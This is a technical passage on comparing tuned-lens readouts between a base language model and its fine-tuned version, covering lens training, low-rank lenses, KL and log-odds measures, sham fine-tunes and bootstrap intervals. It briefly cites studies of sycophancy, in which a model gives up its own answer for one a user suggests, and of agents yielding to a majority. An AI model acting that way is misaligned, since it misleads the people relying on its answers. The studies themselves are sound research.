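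Narrow fine-tuning can add a nearly constant vector to hidden states even on unrelated text. In the preference example, a reused lens might show a difference between the models before either option appears in the prompt. That difference isn't necessarily an error. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along this vector with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the later layers were evidently using the vector rather than cancelling it. But the vector is present whatever the options are, so its effect at the answer position is not evidence that the model has compared them.

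The effect depends on how narrow the training data is. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat tuning left few or none.

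## Training a separate lens for each model

If fine-tuning has moved the hidden states too far for the base model's translators, a researcher can train a second lens on the fine-tuned model. For most open models this takes little compute. It is harder to make sure that differences between the two lenses come from the models and not from how the researcher trained them.

### The original recipe

Belrose and colleagues take their training text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining corpus when it is available. They join the documents, cut them into chunks of 2,048 tokens and run the frozen model on each chunk to obtain the hidden states and endpoints. They also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer instead of keeping the model's own, but this took considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

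Every translator starts at the identity. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each previous update over into the next. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and the weight decay is 0.001. Each step uses $2^{18}$ tokens, or 128 chunks. Training doesn't stop when the loss flattens, but always after 250 steps:

$$250 \times 2^{18} = 65{,}536{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

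The code trains a full set of translators in under an hour on a single machine with eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues then evaluate the lens on 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of the validation data.

The recipe includes an optional step that runs the model's own last layer between the translator and the output head. A researcher comparing two models should probably skip this step, because it could send each model's readouts through a different last layer.

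For the preference example, the general training text also needs some forced-choice prompts. Their answer positions need extra weight because the loss averages over all tokens. With 10,000 forced-choice prompts in a budget of 65.5 million tokens, the answer positions make up 0.015% of the loss. Weighting each of them about 66 times as heavily would raise their share to 1%. With that extra weight, a translator could memorise a few thousand similar prompts, so the prompts have to be varied. The evaluation prompts should use payments and gambles that don't appear in the training set.

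A single score over those prompts can make the lens look more accurate than it is. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes/no questions by correlating their log-odds. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 in the two groups formed by splitting the questions by correct answer. Much of the overall correlation came from the models agreeing on which answer was right, and less from agreeing on how strongly to favour it. The same could happen between a lens and its own model, so it is worth scoring the lens separately on prompts where the model picks the payment and prompts where it picks the gamble.

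Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from the prompts and recorded how the log-odds changed. These changes correlated less between models than the log-odds themselves did, with a median squared correlation of 0.45 versus 0.72. A similar test for a lens would delete the word "guaranteed" from a prompt and check whether the readout near the end of the network changes in the same way as the model's final output.

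### Parameters and memory

A full translator for hidden states of width $d$ has $d^2 + d$ parameters. For a 13-billion-parameter model of width 5,120 with 40 layers, the lens therefore has

$$40 \times (5{,}120^2 + 5{,}120) \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, about a twelfth as many as the model. Training one lens for the base model and another for the edited model doubles that.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with a framework called OmniLens. It restricts each translator's matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction:

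$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, C_\ell D_\ell$$

$C_\ell$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $D_\ell$ is an $r \times d$ matrix, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Together, the two matrices and the offset have $2dr + d$ parameters. The default rank $r$ is 64. The table applies both formulas to a lens with one translator per layer. The memory figures use the 12 bytes per parameter that Pettyjohn and colleagues give for the translators, their gradients and the state of the Adam optimiser.

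| Model | Width | Layers | Full lens, parameters | Rank-64 lens, parameters | Memory, full and rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 537 million | 17 million | 6.4 GB, 0.2 GB |
| 13B example | 5,120 | 40 | 1.05 billion | 26 million | 12.6 GB, 0.3 GB |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 5.4 billion | 85 million | 64 GB, 1.0 GB |

The low-rank lens loses some accuracy, mostly in early layers. On GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 lens had a divergence from the endpoint of 0.043 nats at the final layer, compared with 0.041 for a full lens. Averaged over all 12 layers, the divergence was 0.600 nats for the rank-64 lens and 0.543 for the full lens. In the first layer, the two lenses gave the same top token at only 57% of positions.

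Scoring the whole vocabulary for every lens at every token also takes memory, and OmniLens offers two ways to reduce the amount. The first, Top-k, trains the lens only on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. On GPT-2 Small, keeping 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB but raised the average divergence over the layers from 0.600 to 1.053 nats. The second adds a random sample of the remaining tokens and reweights the sampled tokens so that the gradients are correct on average. With 256 top tokens and 256 sampled ones, peak memory was 8.2 GB and the average divergence was 0.637 nats.

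The second method is safer for comparing models. Top-k selects tokens based on each model's endpoint, so the base and edited lenses would train on different tokens wherever the endpoints differ. Top-k is also least accurate in the early layers, where a researcher may be looking for the first signs of a difference.

Pettyjohn and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs, or the equivalent, to train a lens for the 8B model, and about 360 hours for the 70B model. Those lenses cover six kinds of activation per layer, including the hidden state after the layer, so a researcher who wants only that hidden state should need less time.

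In a preliminary test, they also found that changing the training corpus made a negligible difference to the divergence at every layer. They take this to suggest that the quality of a lens depends mainly on the model, but say that they did not study the question systematically. The test suggests that the choice between general corpora matters little, but a change in divergence at the answer positions of forced choices would barely affect the average. Galichin and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed chat text less well when trained on pretraining text, which is a reason to include some chats in the lens's training data.

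### Three ways to train the second lens

The simplest design trains each lens separately, starting from the identity map. Belrose and colleagues did this for LLaMA and Vicuna. It seems to be the only one of the three designs that has been tested on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Training a separate lens for each model probably gives high fidelity, but it can make the models harder to compare because two equally accurate lenses can still disagree. In an OmniLens experiment on GPT-2 Small, a rank-384 lens had as many matrix parameters as a full lens and almost the same average divergence (0.539 against 0.543 nats), but the two had the same top token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. The lenses had different forms, so this doesn't cleanly measure the effect of repeating the training. It does show that individual readouts can differ a lot even when both lenses have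 good average scores. Between two models, that difference would look like an effect of fine-tuning.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the problem by comparing prompts within each model. They studied sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer for one that the user or an authority suggests. They used a subsample of the RedPajama corpus to train a separate tuned lens for each of three instruction-tuned models. At each layer, they measured the logit gap between the answer the model gives to a neutral prompt and the answer it gives after the suggestion. The same lens decodes both prompts, so a change in the gap can't come from a change of translator.

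A researcher could borrow this for the preference example by comparing two prompts in each model before comparing the models. Write the edited model's readout as $w_E \cdot h + c_E$, again ignoring normalisation. For two prompts with hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference is

$$(w_E \cdot h_1 + c_E) - (w_E \cdot h_2 + c_E) = w_E \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

Each lens's offset cancels, so the offsets can no longer create a difference between the models, but the directions $w_B$ and $w_E$ still can.

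The second design starts the edited model's lens from the base translators instead of the identity. In directions that the training text doesn't constrain, the new lens keeps the mapping learned on the base model, so fewer differences between the lenses should be accidental. But the new lens gets more training than the old one. To correct for this, the researcher can make two copies of the base translators and train one further on the base model and the other on the edited model, using the same batches in the same order.

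If training stops too early, such a lens ends up between a reused lens and a fully retrained one. In the two-coordinate example where later layers cancel a shift, the base translator computes $2h_1$ and the correct rule for the edited model is $2h_1 - 2$. A lens that has learned only half of the offset computes $2h_1 - 1 = 3$ and gives A a probability of 0.95. This reduces the false difference from 0.13 to 0.04 nats.

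A variant would freeze the base translators and learn only a low-rank correction to them, which limits how far the two lenses can differ. The rank would need testing. In GPT-2 Small, the best rank-64 approximation of the difference between a full translator and the identity matrix captured only 59% of that difference's sum of squared entries. Cutting a trained translator down to rank 64 raised the final-layer divergence by 54%, though training at rank 64 from the start worked much better than cutting the rank afterward. Correcting for the difference between two versions of one model may take a lower rank than translating from a middle layer to the last, but nobody seems to have measured this.

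In the third design, one set of translators $S$ serves both models. The researcher trains it on the hidden states of both and minimises the average of the two losses:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P_B \,\|\, R(B,S,B))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P_E \,\|\, R(E,S,E))\big]$$

Here $P_B$ and $P_E$ are the models' endpoints. If the output head is also the same, the shared lens must give identical readouts for identical hidden states, as a reused lens does. Unlike a reused lens, the shared lens is trained on the edited model's states. In the example where fine-tuning starts to use $h_2$, the shared lens could learn $2h_1 - 4h_2$, which is correct for both models if $h_2$ stays at zero in the base model. It would then detect the reversal that the base lens misses.

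A shared lens can't match both models when the same hidden state leads to different final outputs. For example, if fine-tuning changes only the later layers, so that the state $(1, 0)$ leads to A with probability 0.88 in the base model and 0.12 in the fine-tuned one, the best shared prediction is 0.5. The lens correctly shows no difference between the two models' hidden states, but its prediction is 0.33 nats from each model's final output.

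It may also learn to recognise which model a state came from. Suppose that the nearly constant vector that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning sets some coordinate $m$ to 1 in the edited model, while $m$ is 0 in the base model. The shared lens can then compute

$$w \cdot h + c + \delta m$$

which amounts to a separate offset for each model. If the edited model favours the payment by 1.39 logits on average, the lens can learn $\delta = 1.39$ and show that preference at any layer where the coordinate appears, whether or not the model has compared the options there. Predicting the model's identity from the hidden states with a simple classifier would reveal whether such a coordinate exists, although not whether the lens uses it.

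No published test seems to have compared an independently trained lens with either a shared lens or one initialized from the base translators, using a base model and its fine-tuned version. Until someone does this, retraining two copies of the base translators, one for each model, seems like a sensible default, with the original base lens used for a second reading.

### What has to match between the two lenses

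Both lenses should be trained on the same text, split into the same chunks. If each lens is instead trained on the kind of text its model handles best, such as web pages for the base model and chats for the fine-tuned one, the translators can differ simply because their training text differed. Using the same mixture for both avoids this, even though some of it will be unlike the text one of the models was trained on.

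The prompt format has to match for the same reason. If the final comparison uses a chat template, both training sets should contain the template, including the tokens just before the reply. If the researcher shows one model every pair of options in both orders, the other model should be shown both orders too.

A full translator that starts at the identity has no random starting values, so the seed mainly affects the order of the data. OmniLens, however, initializes one of its two low-rank matrices randomly, so the lenses for the base and fine-tuned models should start from the same random values. Repeating the whole procedure with several seeds shows how much the comparison varies by chance.

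The lenses should also be trained with the same optimiser, learning rate, rank and loss. Pettyjohn and colleagues use AdamW with no weight decay, whereas the original recipe uses a different optimiser. Either setup may produce a good lens, but a base lens downloaded from an online collection is a poor comparison for a new one trained with other settings.

Equal token budgets don't guarantee equal convergence. In the OmniLens runs on GPT-2 Small, the divergence after 250 steps was 12% to 35% higher than after 1,000. Part of that gap may come from the learning rate, which was still high at step 250 of the longer schedule. On the 70B model, where training ran for 250 steps, the early layers levelled off by about step 80 and the last layers near step 180, except the final one, which was still improving when training ended.

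Training for a fixed number of steps is most likely to undertrain the lens at late layers, which supervised fine-tuning also tends to change most. If the fine-tuned model's lens converges more slowly there, its remaining error could be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning. The researcher should save both lenses at several points during training, plot the held-out divergence for each layer, and train both for the same number of steps, continuing until the slower one has levelled off.

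### What a well-trained lens can still miss

Matching the training settings can't fix a lens that was trained on the wrong target for the question being studied. A lens is usually trained to match the model's own final output, but hidden states may contain information that doesn't appear in that output.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose next token depends on a hidden state. The researchers had defined these processes, so they knew the true probability of every next token, and they trained tuned lenses to match those probabilities instead of the models' final outputs. For most combinations of process and model, the lens readouts were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was.

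Balcells and colleagues conclude that the output reflects the predictive information in the hidden states only imperfectly. An ordinary tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so little in its training would lead it to show the rest. Suppose the base model's middle layers already separate payments from gambles, but its output is still an even split. The lens could show 0.5 for the base model and 0.8 for the fine-tuned one. A researcher might then conclude that fine-tuning created the distinction, when it only connected an existing distinction to the output.

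Changing the target is also risky. If the researcher trained both lenses to predict "the payment" on every prompt, each would learn to use any feature that identifies the payment. Both models would then appear to prefer the payment, even though the base model has no preference.

At some positions, the next-token prediction that a tuned lens learns to match may not mean much. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) studies language models that take image patches as input, after a small network has converted each patch into a vector. Its main setup freezes the language model and trains only the converter, with a loss that covers the words of the caption but not the image positions. Nothing in this training shapes the model's next-token prediction at an image patch.

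The states at those positions still had readable content. Krojer and colleagues compared them with stored hidden states from ordinary sentences and used the closest matches as descriptions. An AI judge rated 68% of image positions as interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and the layers examined. In the early layers, the image states most resembled text states from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. An early-layer translator trained on text would therefore receive states like those that text usually produces only in much later layers.

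Chat models may have a milder version of this problem, since developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the reply. Fine-tuning then changes the endpoints inside the user's message only as a side effect. The answer position is less of a concern because its endpoint predicts the first token of the reply, but much of the training signal for a lens trained on whole chats would come from the other positions.

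The layer a lens points to can also depend on how the lens was trained. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that helps a model answer questions requiring two facts by adding the missing information to the hidden state at one layer, and they used lenses to choose that layer. Of the lenses they compared on the 8B model, only the one trained with top tokens plus a random sample pointed to a middle layer and stayed close to the best choice with all three training seeds. A strong intervention at that layer achieved 61% of the largest possible gain, compared with 34% at the final layer. Finding where two models diverge is a different task, but it also depends on picking one layer from a lens's readouts, so a result that puts the preference at layer 18 should be shown to hold across training seeds and training losses.

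## Calibrating layer-by-layer KL comparisons

Suppose a researcher has trained both lenses carefully and measures a KL divergence of 0.09 nats between the base and edited models at layer 12. To interpret that number, the researcher needs to know which distributions the divergence compares and how many nats the same procedure would give for two models with the same preference.

### Distance from an endpoint and distance between models

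Layer-by-layer curves can show either of two quantities, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Write $R_B$ and $R_E$ for the two models' readouts at some layer, and $P_B$ and $P_E$ for their endpoints. The endpoint gap is

$$G = D_{KL}(R_E \,\|\, P_E) - D_{KL}(R_B \,\|\, P_B)$$

It shows how much farther the edited model is from its own final prediction than the base model is from its own. The same-layer divergence compares the two readouts directly:

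$$D = D_{KL}(R_B \,\|\, R_E)$$

Either $D$ or $G$ can be zero when the other is not. In the preference example, the endpoints give "A" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. If both readouts at layer 10 are even splits, then $D = 0$ but $G = 0.223$ nats, because the edited model's readout still differs from its endpoint and the base model's does not. If each readout has reached its own endpoint by layer 30, then $G = 0$ and $D = 0.223$. A plot of $G$ would therefore show a gap at layer 10, where the models agree, and none at layer 30, where they disagree. Finding the layer where a preference appears requires $D$. The endpoint gap $G$ helps show whether fine-tuning makes a model settle on its answer earlier or later.

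The order of the two distributions also affects $G$. The tuned lens's training loss puts the endpoint first, whereas the formula above puts the readout first. If the readout is split evenly between two tokens and the endpoint gives one of them 0.99, the training loss is 0.64 nats, but the readout-first value is 1.61. So if fine-tuning makes a model more confident in its answers, $G$ rises at every layer where the readout is still close to even, even if those layers have not changed.

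For $D$, neither model has a natural claim to come first. Some researchers avoid the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M$:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Dalton used Jensen-Shannon divergence over the whole vocabulary to compare Jacobian-lens readouts from pairs of Olmo-3 checkpoints. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. It is also much smaller than KL divergence. For two-outcome distributions that give the first outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.051 nats, about a quarter of the KL divergence in either direction.

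Two KL results in the same unit aren't necessarily comparable. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) reports KL in bits per byte, as Belrose and colleagues do for their transferred lenses. But the 2025 figures measure how far apart whole language models are on 10,000 texts, while the lens figures measure how far a lens's readout is from one model's final output.

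### Full-vocabulary and answer-only KL

A full-vocabulary KL divergence mixes the preference with everything else that fine-tuning changed. Let $m_B$ and $m_E$ be the total probability that each readout gives to the two answer letters. The divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

$$D_{\text{full}} = D_{\text{mass}} + m_B\, D_{\text{letters}} + (1 - m_B)\, D_{\text{other}}$$

$D_{\text{mass}}$ compares the two readouts over only two outcomes, "a letter" and "anything else". $D_{\text{letters}}$ compares how they divide probability between "A" and "B", after rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to one. $D_{\text{other}}$ does the same for the remaining tokens.

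Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to reply with a letter, as the prompt requests, but gives it no preference between the options. The letters' total probability rises from 0.60 to 0.98, the split between them stays even, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The answer-only KL is zero, but the full-vocabulary KL is 0.90 nats, about four times the KL from the preference in the running example.

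The opposite error occurs when the letters have little probability, because $m_B$ shrinks their contribution. Answer-only KL fixes this, but it can magnify a meaningless ratio. If a readout at layer 3 gives the two letters a combined probability of one in a million, their relative probabilities may not reflect a choice. The researcher should therefore plot $m_B$ and $m_E$ next to the answer-only curve and distrust the curve where both are tiny.

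The log-odds of the payment over the gamble is more useful than any KL divergence for locating a preference, because it has a sign. It also makes a bias towards one letter easy to remove. Suppose the model's preference for the payment adds $q$ to the log-odds and its bias towards "A" adds $c$. The log-odds of the payment is then $q + c$ when the payment is option A and $q - c$ when it is option B, so the average over both orders is $q$. This works only if the bias is the same in both orders, so it's worth plotting the two orders separately as well.

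### Why values at different depths are not comparable

A KL divergence of 0.05 nats can be much stronger evidence of a real difference at layer 30 than at layer 6, because lenses are less accurate in early layers. Two readouts with large errors can easily differ by that much by accident, but this is much less likely when the lens reproduces the model's output almost exactly.

KL divergence depends on the probabilities as well as on the shift in logits, and the probabilities also change with depth. So if $D$ doubles between layers 15 and 25, fine-tuning didn't necessarily change the later layer twice as much.

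The endpoint gap has another problem after the last layer, where a correct readout is the endpoint, so $G$ must return to zero whatever fine-tuning did. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens coincide there for the same reason. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies language-model agents that give in to a majority, leaves the last layer out of its lens results. In a comparison between two models, keeping that layer is better because it checks that the code reproduces both endpoints, though it provides no evidence about the lens.

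All this means that each layer needs its own reference value, measured with the same lens, prompts and divergence.

### The convergence gap in six pairs of models

Zhou's *The Convergence Gap* (May 2026) illustrates how much such a measurement depends on its controls. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models using the endpoint gap $G$, a KL divergence with the readout as its first argument. The models are DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and OLMo 2, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned model stayed farther from its final predictions until later in the network than the base model did.

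Instruction tuning may also change the endpoints, for example by making them more confident, which could distort the comparison. Zhou therefore matched token positions from the base and instruction-tuned models by the endpoint's top probability, its entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and the margin between its top two tokens. The matching kept at least 79.6% of the positions. In late layers, the instruction-tuned models were still farther from their endpoints than the base models were, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

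Two more checks left out the endpoint. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbouring layers was 0.052 higher in the instruction-tuned models, and a measure of how often the top token still changes in later layers was 0.203 higher. The 0.052 is on a different scale from the 0.762, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Moving from an even split to 80–20 gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.051 nats, so an increase of 0.052 is not negligible.

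These checks still need a lens to turn each hidden state into a prediction, so a bad lens can distort their results. They also partly depend on the model's final prediction. A model that goes from an even split to 99% has to change its prediction more than one that ends at 60%, so it may also change more between layers. The evidence is strongest where both kinds of check agree, as they do here.

### The same text for both models

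The main comparison used each model's usual input format, with chat templates for the instruction-tuned models and plain text for the base models. The amount of text also differed. Base Mistral contributed about 1.38 million token positions, and its instruction-tuned version about 0.50 million. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the input.

To test this, Zhou had each instruction-tuned model write continuations, then replayed the same tokens through its base model on plain text and through the instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template. A reverse test used continuations written by the base models. The replays used the logit lens on four of the pairs. The table shows the difference in late-layer distance from the endpoint, in nats.

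| Author of the text | Comparison | All positions | Positions with matched endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | Tuned with template − base | 1.181 | 0.548 |
| | Tuned without template − base | 0.549 | 0.202 |
| | Tuned with template − tuned without | 0.632 | 0.357 |
| Base model | Tuned with template − base | 0.610 | 0.025 |
| | Tuned without template − base | 0.429 | 0.012 |
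| | Tuned with template − tuned without | 0.181 | −0.106 |

On text by the instruction-tuned models, the template accounted for slightly more than half of the difference, 0.632 of 1.181 nats. The other 0.549 nats remain when both models receive identical tokens throughout. The replay did not test the base model with a chat template, so it can't show whether the template would have the same effect on that model. If it would, its effect has little to do with instruction tuning.

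The reverse replay gave weaker results. Without matching, the gap with the template was about half as large, with a 95% interval from 0.135 to 1.079. With matching, it was 0.025, and the interval from −0.183 to 0.233 includes zero. Zhou treats this replay only as support for the direction of the effect, because even after matching the endpoints were less balanced than planned.

That is a fair reason to give the matched figures less weight, but they still limit the conclusion. With the same tokens, no template and matched endpoints, the gap is 0.202 nats on one model's text and 0.012 on the other's. Instruction-tuned models may settle later mainly on the kind of text they write, which would still be a finding about instruction tuning, but a narrower one than the 1.181 nats suggest.

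In the forced-choice example, the researcher can control the text much more easily because the model only has to produce one letter. Both models should receive identical token IDs, which the code can check before comparing hidden states. Running every prompt with and without the chat template in both models adds the condition missing from the replay. If the models reason before they answer, the researcher should replay each model's reasoning, because a result that appears with only one model's reasoning may reflect the text more than the preference.

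### Could a reused lens have produced the tuned-lens gap?

The gap is almost twice as large with the tuned lens as with the logit lens (0.762 against 0.425 nats). How to interpret this depends partly on whether each checkpoint had its own lens. The project's code repository, *First-Divergence Factorial Diffing for Post-Trained Language Models*, lists a tuned-lens measurement for "6 models × 2 variants", which could mean either twelve separate lenses or six lenses each applied to two checkpoints.

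If the instruction-tuned models shared the base models' lenses, part of the gap could be a transfer penalty. The worst penalty in the LLaMA-to-Vicuna test was 0.3 bits per byte, or roughly 0.71 to 0.83 nats per token. The tuned-lens gap of 0.762 falls within that range, so a transfer penalty could in principle account for all of it, even if the models did not differ in when they settle.

The match in size is suggestive at most. The conversion to nats assumes a particular number of bytes per token. The Vicuna figure is an upper limit over layers, measured on general text, whereas Zhou averaged over late layers and matched endpoints. The two results also use opposite KL directions, which can change a value by a factor of 2.5 when the endpoint is confident, as with the even readout.

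The logit-lens gap of 0.425 cannot come from a reused translator, since the logit lens has none. It could reflect a change in what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens omits. If each checkpoint had its own tuned lens, the tuned-lens gap could also include a difference in how well the two lenses had converged. Reporting each lens's held-out error on both models would separate these possibilities much better than comparing figures across papers.

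### Crossing both models with both lenses

The same idea suggests a better design for the preference example, in which the researcher trains one lens on each model and applies both lenses to both models' hidden states. The post *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* did this with sparse autoencoders, training one on each model of a pair and testing it on the other's activations. *Silent Dissent* did part of this with Jacobian lenses. The available lens for Gemma came from the base model, so its main analysis used a lens refitted on the instruction-tuned version, with the base lens as a secondary readout.

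Let $g(s, t)$ be the log-odds of the payment over the gamble when the hidden state comes from model $s$ and the translator from model $t$, with one output head throughout. The difference between the two models' hidden states, as lens $t$ reads them, is the state effect:

$$g(E, t) - g(B, t)$$

The effect of swapping the translator while keeping the hidden state is the lens effect:

$$g(s, E) - g(s, B)$$

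The usual comparison between two retrained lenses, $g(E,E) - g(B,B)$, equals the average of the two state effects plus the average of the two lens effects. KL divergences don't add up this way, which is another reason to decompose the comparison in log-odds.

Applied to the two-coordinate model, the four readings distinguish cases that a single pair of curves confuses. Here answer A stands for the payment.

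| What fine-tuning changes | State effect, base lens | State effect, edited lens | Lens effect, base state | Lens effect, edited state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a shift that later layers cancel | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Uses a direction that the old translator ignores | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Changes only later layers | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

With separate lenses, the new direction and the change in later layers both gave a difference of 1.52 nats. In the crossed design, the edited lens shows a state effect for the new direction but none for the change in later layers. For the cancelled shift, both lenses show that the hidden states moved, while the translators changed by an equal amount in the opposite direction.

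The design depends on the edited lens working on base states, which it may not do. If the new coordinate never varied in the edited lens's training data, the lens could have learned a constant instead of a weight for that coordinate. The new direction would then look exactly like a change in later layers. The distance between the hidden states still distinguishes the two cases, so the researcher should report it next to the grid.

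If fine-tuning changed the output head, the whole grid needs repeating with the other head. Zhou (2026) made this check in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, when combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. The main effect was 1.680 logits with the instruction-tuned model's final normalisation and head, and 1.704 with the base model's. The choice hardly mattered there, but Dalton's Olmo-3 results show that we can't assume the same when a lens replaces the late layers.

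### Noise floors and sham fine-tunes

Two lenses trained on the same model will disagree a little, and KL divergence turns any disagreement into a positive number. Suppose two lenses for the base model read the same hidden states, and their log-odds differ by 0.5, in one direction on half the prompts and in the other direction on the rest. The average signed difference is zero. But near an even split, a difference of $\delta$ in the log-odds gives a KL divergence of about

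$$\frac{\delta^2}{8}$$

so every prompt contributes about 0.031 nats, and so does the average. This is the noise floor for a comparison between separate lenses. More prompts will measure it more precisely but won't reduce it.

To estimate how much KL divergence comes from randomness in lens training, a researcher can train two lenses on the base model with different seeds, apply both to the same hidden states and compute the KL divergence between their outputs at every layer. For a full tuned lens, the two runs should differ in the order or sample of the training text. Repeating the procedure on the fine-tuned model shows whether its lens varies more between training runs.

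Existing lenses allow a rougher estimate. The collection *Tuned Lenses* includes three for OLMo-3 7B, trained on the model's pretraining mix, educational web pages and The Pile. Comparing their readouts would show the combined effect of the training run and the corpus. A careful comparison of two models trains both lenses on the same corpus, so this estimate will probably be too high.

An overall similarity score is a poor substitute for checking the log-odds directly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a lens for the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B on 1 to 1,000 prompts and used CKA to compare the lens's geometry across layers. With 100 prompts, the pattern already closely resembled the one from 1,000, and a broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt. This is reassuring about how much text a lens needs, but a stable pattern across layers doesn't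 guarantee stable log-odds at one answer position.

Using one lens for both models removes the noise from the lens's training seed only when the models' hidden states are identical. If the states differ, a lens trained with another seed may give a slightly different direction and change the measured state effect, so the researcher should repeat the measurement with each seed and report the spread.

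Fine-tuning also moves hidden states in ways unrelated to the preference. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models*, measured the per-token KL divergence between language models trained with different random seeds. The divergence fell sharply early in training and then rose sharply, so identical training recipes do not lead to identical predictions. An edited model can likewise differ from its base for incidental reasons.

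A sham fine-tune estimates this incidental movement. The researcher trains another copy of the base model on unrelated data, using the same method, learning rate and number of steps, then runs the same lens comparison on it. Zhou's companion paper reports something close to a sham, using two LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on code and one on biomedical text. Both adapters learned their subjects, with losses on held-out text falling by 4.66% and 4.81%, respectively. On the main set of general prompts, the effect under study was −0.002 logits for the code adapter and 0.018 for the biomedical one. For instruction-tuned descendants of the same base model, it averaged 0.959 logits on instruction and formatting prompts.

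On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical adapter had an effect of 0.283. A sham is therefore a control only for prompts unrelated to its training data. In the preference example, a sham trained on code would control for generic changes to the model but not for the effects of seeing many questions about money. A second sham could be trained on the same payment-and-gamble prompts, with the correct answer to each chosen at random. It would learn the topic and the reply format without learning to favour the payment.

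The last control is to fine-tune only the late layers, for example layers 25 to 32. A common lens and head must then show zero difference between the models before layer 25, so any KL divergence measured there with separately trained lenses comes from the lenses. This control shows how far back a late change can appear to reach, which averaging over seeds would not reveal.

### Intervals that treat the prompt as the unit

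A test with 200 payment-and-gamble pairs, each presented in two orders and measured at 32 layers, yields 12,800 differences between the models but at most 200 independent observations. Both orders of a pair have the same content, and a prompt that produces an unusual difference at layer 17 will probably produce one at layer 18 too. Treating all 12,800 differences as independent would make the confidence intervals far too narrow.

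A bootstrap handles this by drawing 200 pairs at random with replacement, keeping both orders, all layers and all lens readings of a pair together, and recomputing the curves. Dalton resampled whole arithmetic problems this way 10,000 times, and Zhou resampled prompts. Zhou notes in a companion paper that these intervals describe precision over the sampled prompts for the released checkpoints, and do not cover other model families or training recipes. Another developer's preference fine-tune could have a different onset even if the interval around this one is very narrow.

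Searching many layers for the earliest difference also makes a false positive more likely. If layers 1 to 17 had no real effect and their readings were independent, ordinary 95% intervals would falsely show a positive effect in at least one of them about 35% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the rate is probably lower, but still well above the 2.5% expected for a single layer. Simultaneous intervals correct for this. For each bootstrap sample, the researcher finds the layer whose estimate deviates most from the original, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width, in standard errors, of every layer's interval.

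Even with correct intervals, a significant effect at layer 18 and a non-significant one at layer 17 do not show that the layers differ. In Dalton's results, for example, letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy significantly for the final Olmo-3 checkpoint but not for the supervised one. When Dalton compared the two gains on the same 290 problems, they were 6.2 and 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.1 to 9.7, so the data did not establish that the final checkpoint benefited more. A claim that the preference appears at layer 18 but not at layer 17 needs the same kind of direct comparison.

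### When to call a layer the onset

With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the researcher should decide in advance how large an effect matters. For a preference whose final size is 1.39 in log-odds, a threshold of 0.2 seems reasonable. A shift of that size would move an even split to about 55–45.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each state effect is the change in the log-odds of the payment from the base model to the edited model, minus the corresponding change for the sham. Brackets show simultaneous 95% intervals. The last two columns give answer-only KL divergences between separately trained lenses and between two seeds on the base model.

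| Layer | State effect, base lens | State effect, edited lens | KL with separate lenses, nats | Two-seed floor, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
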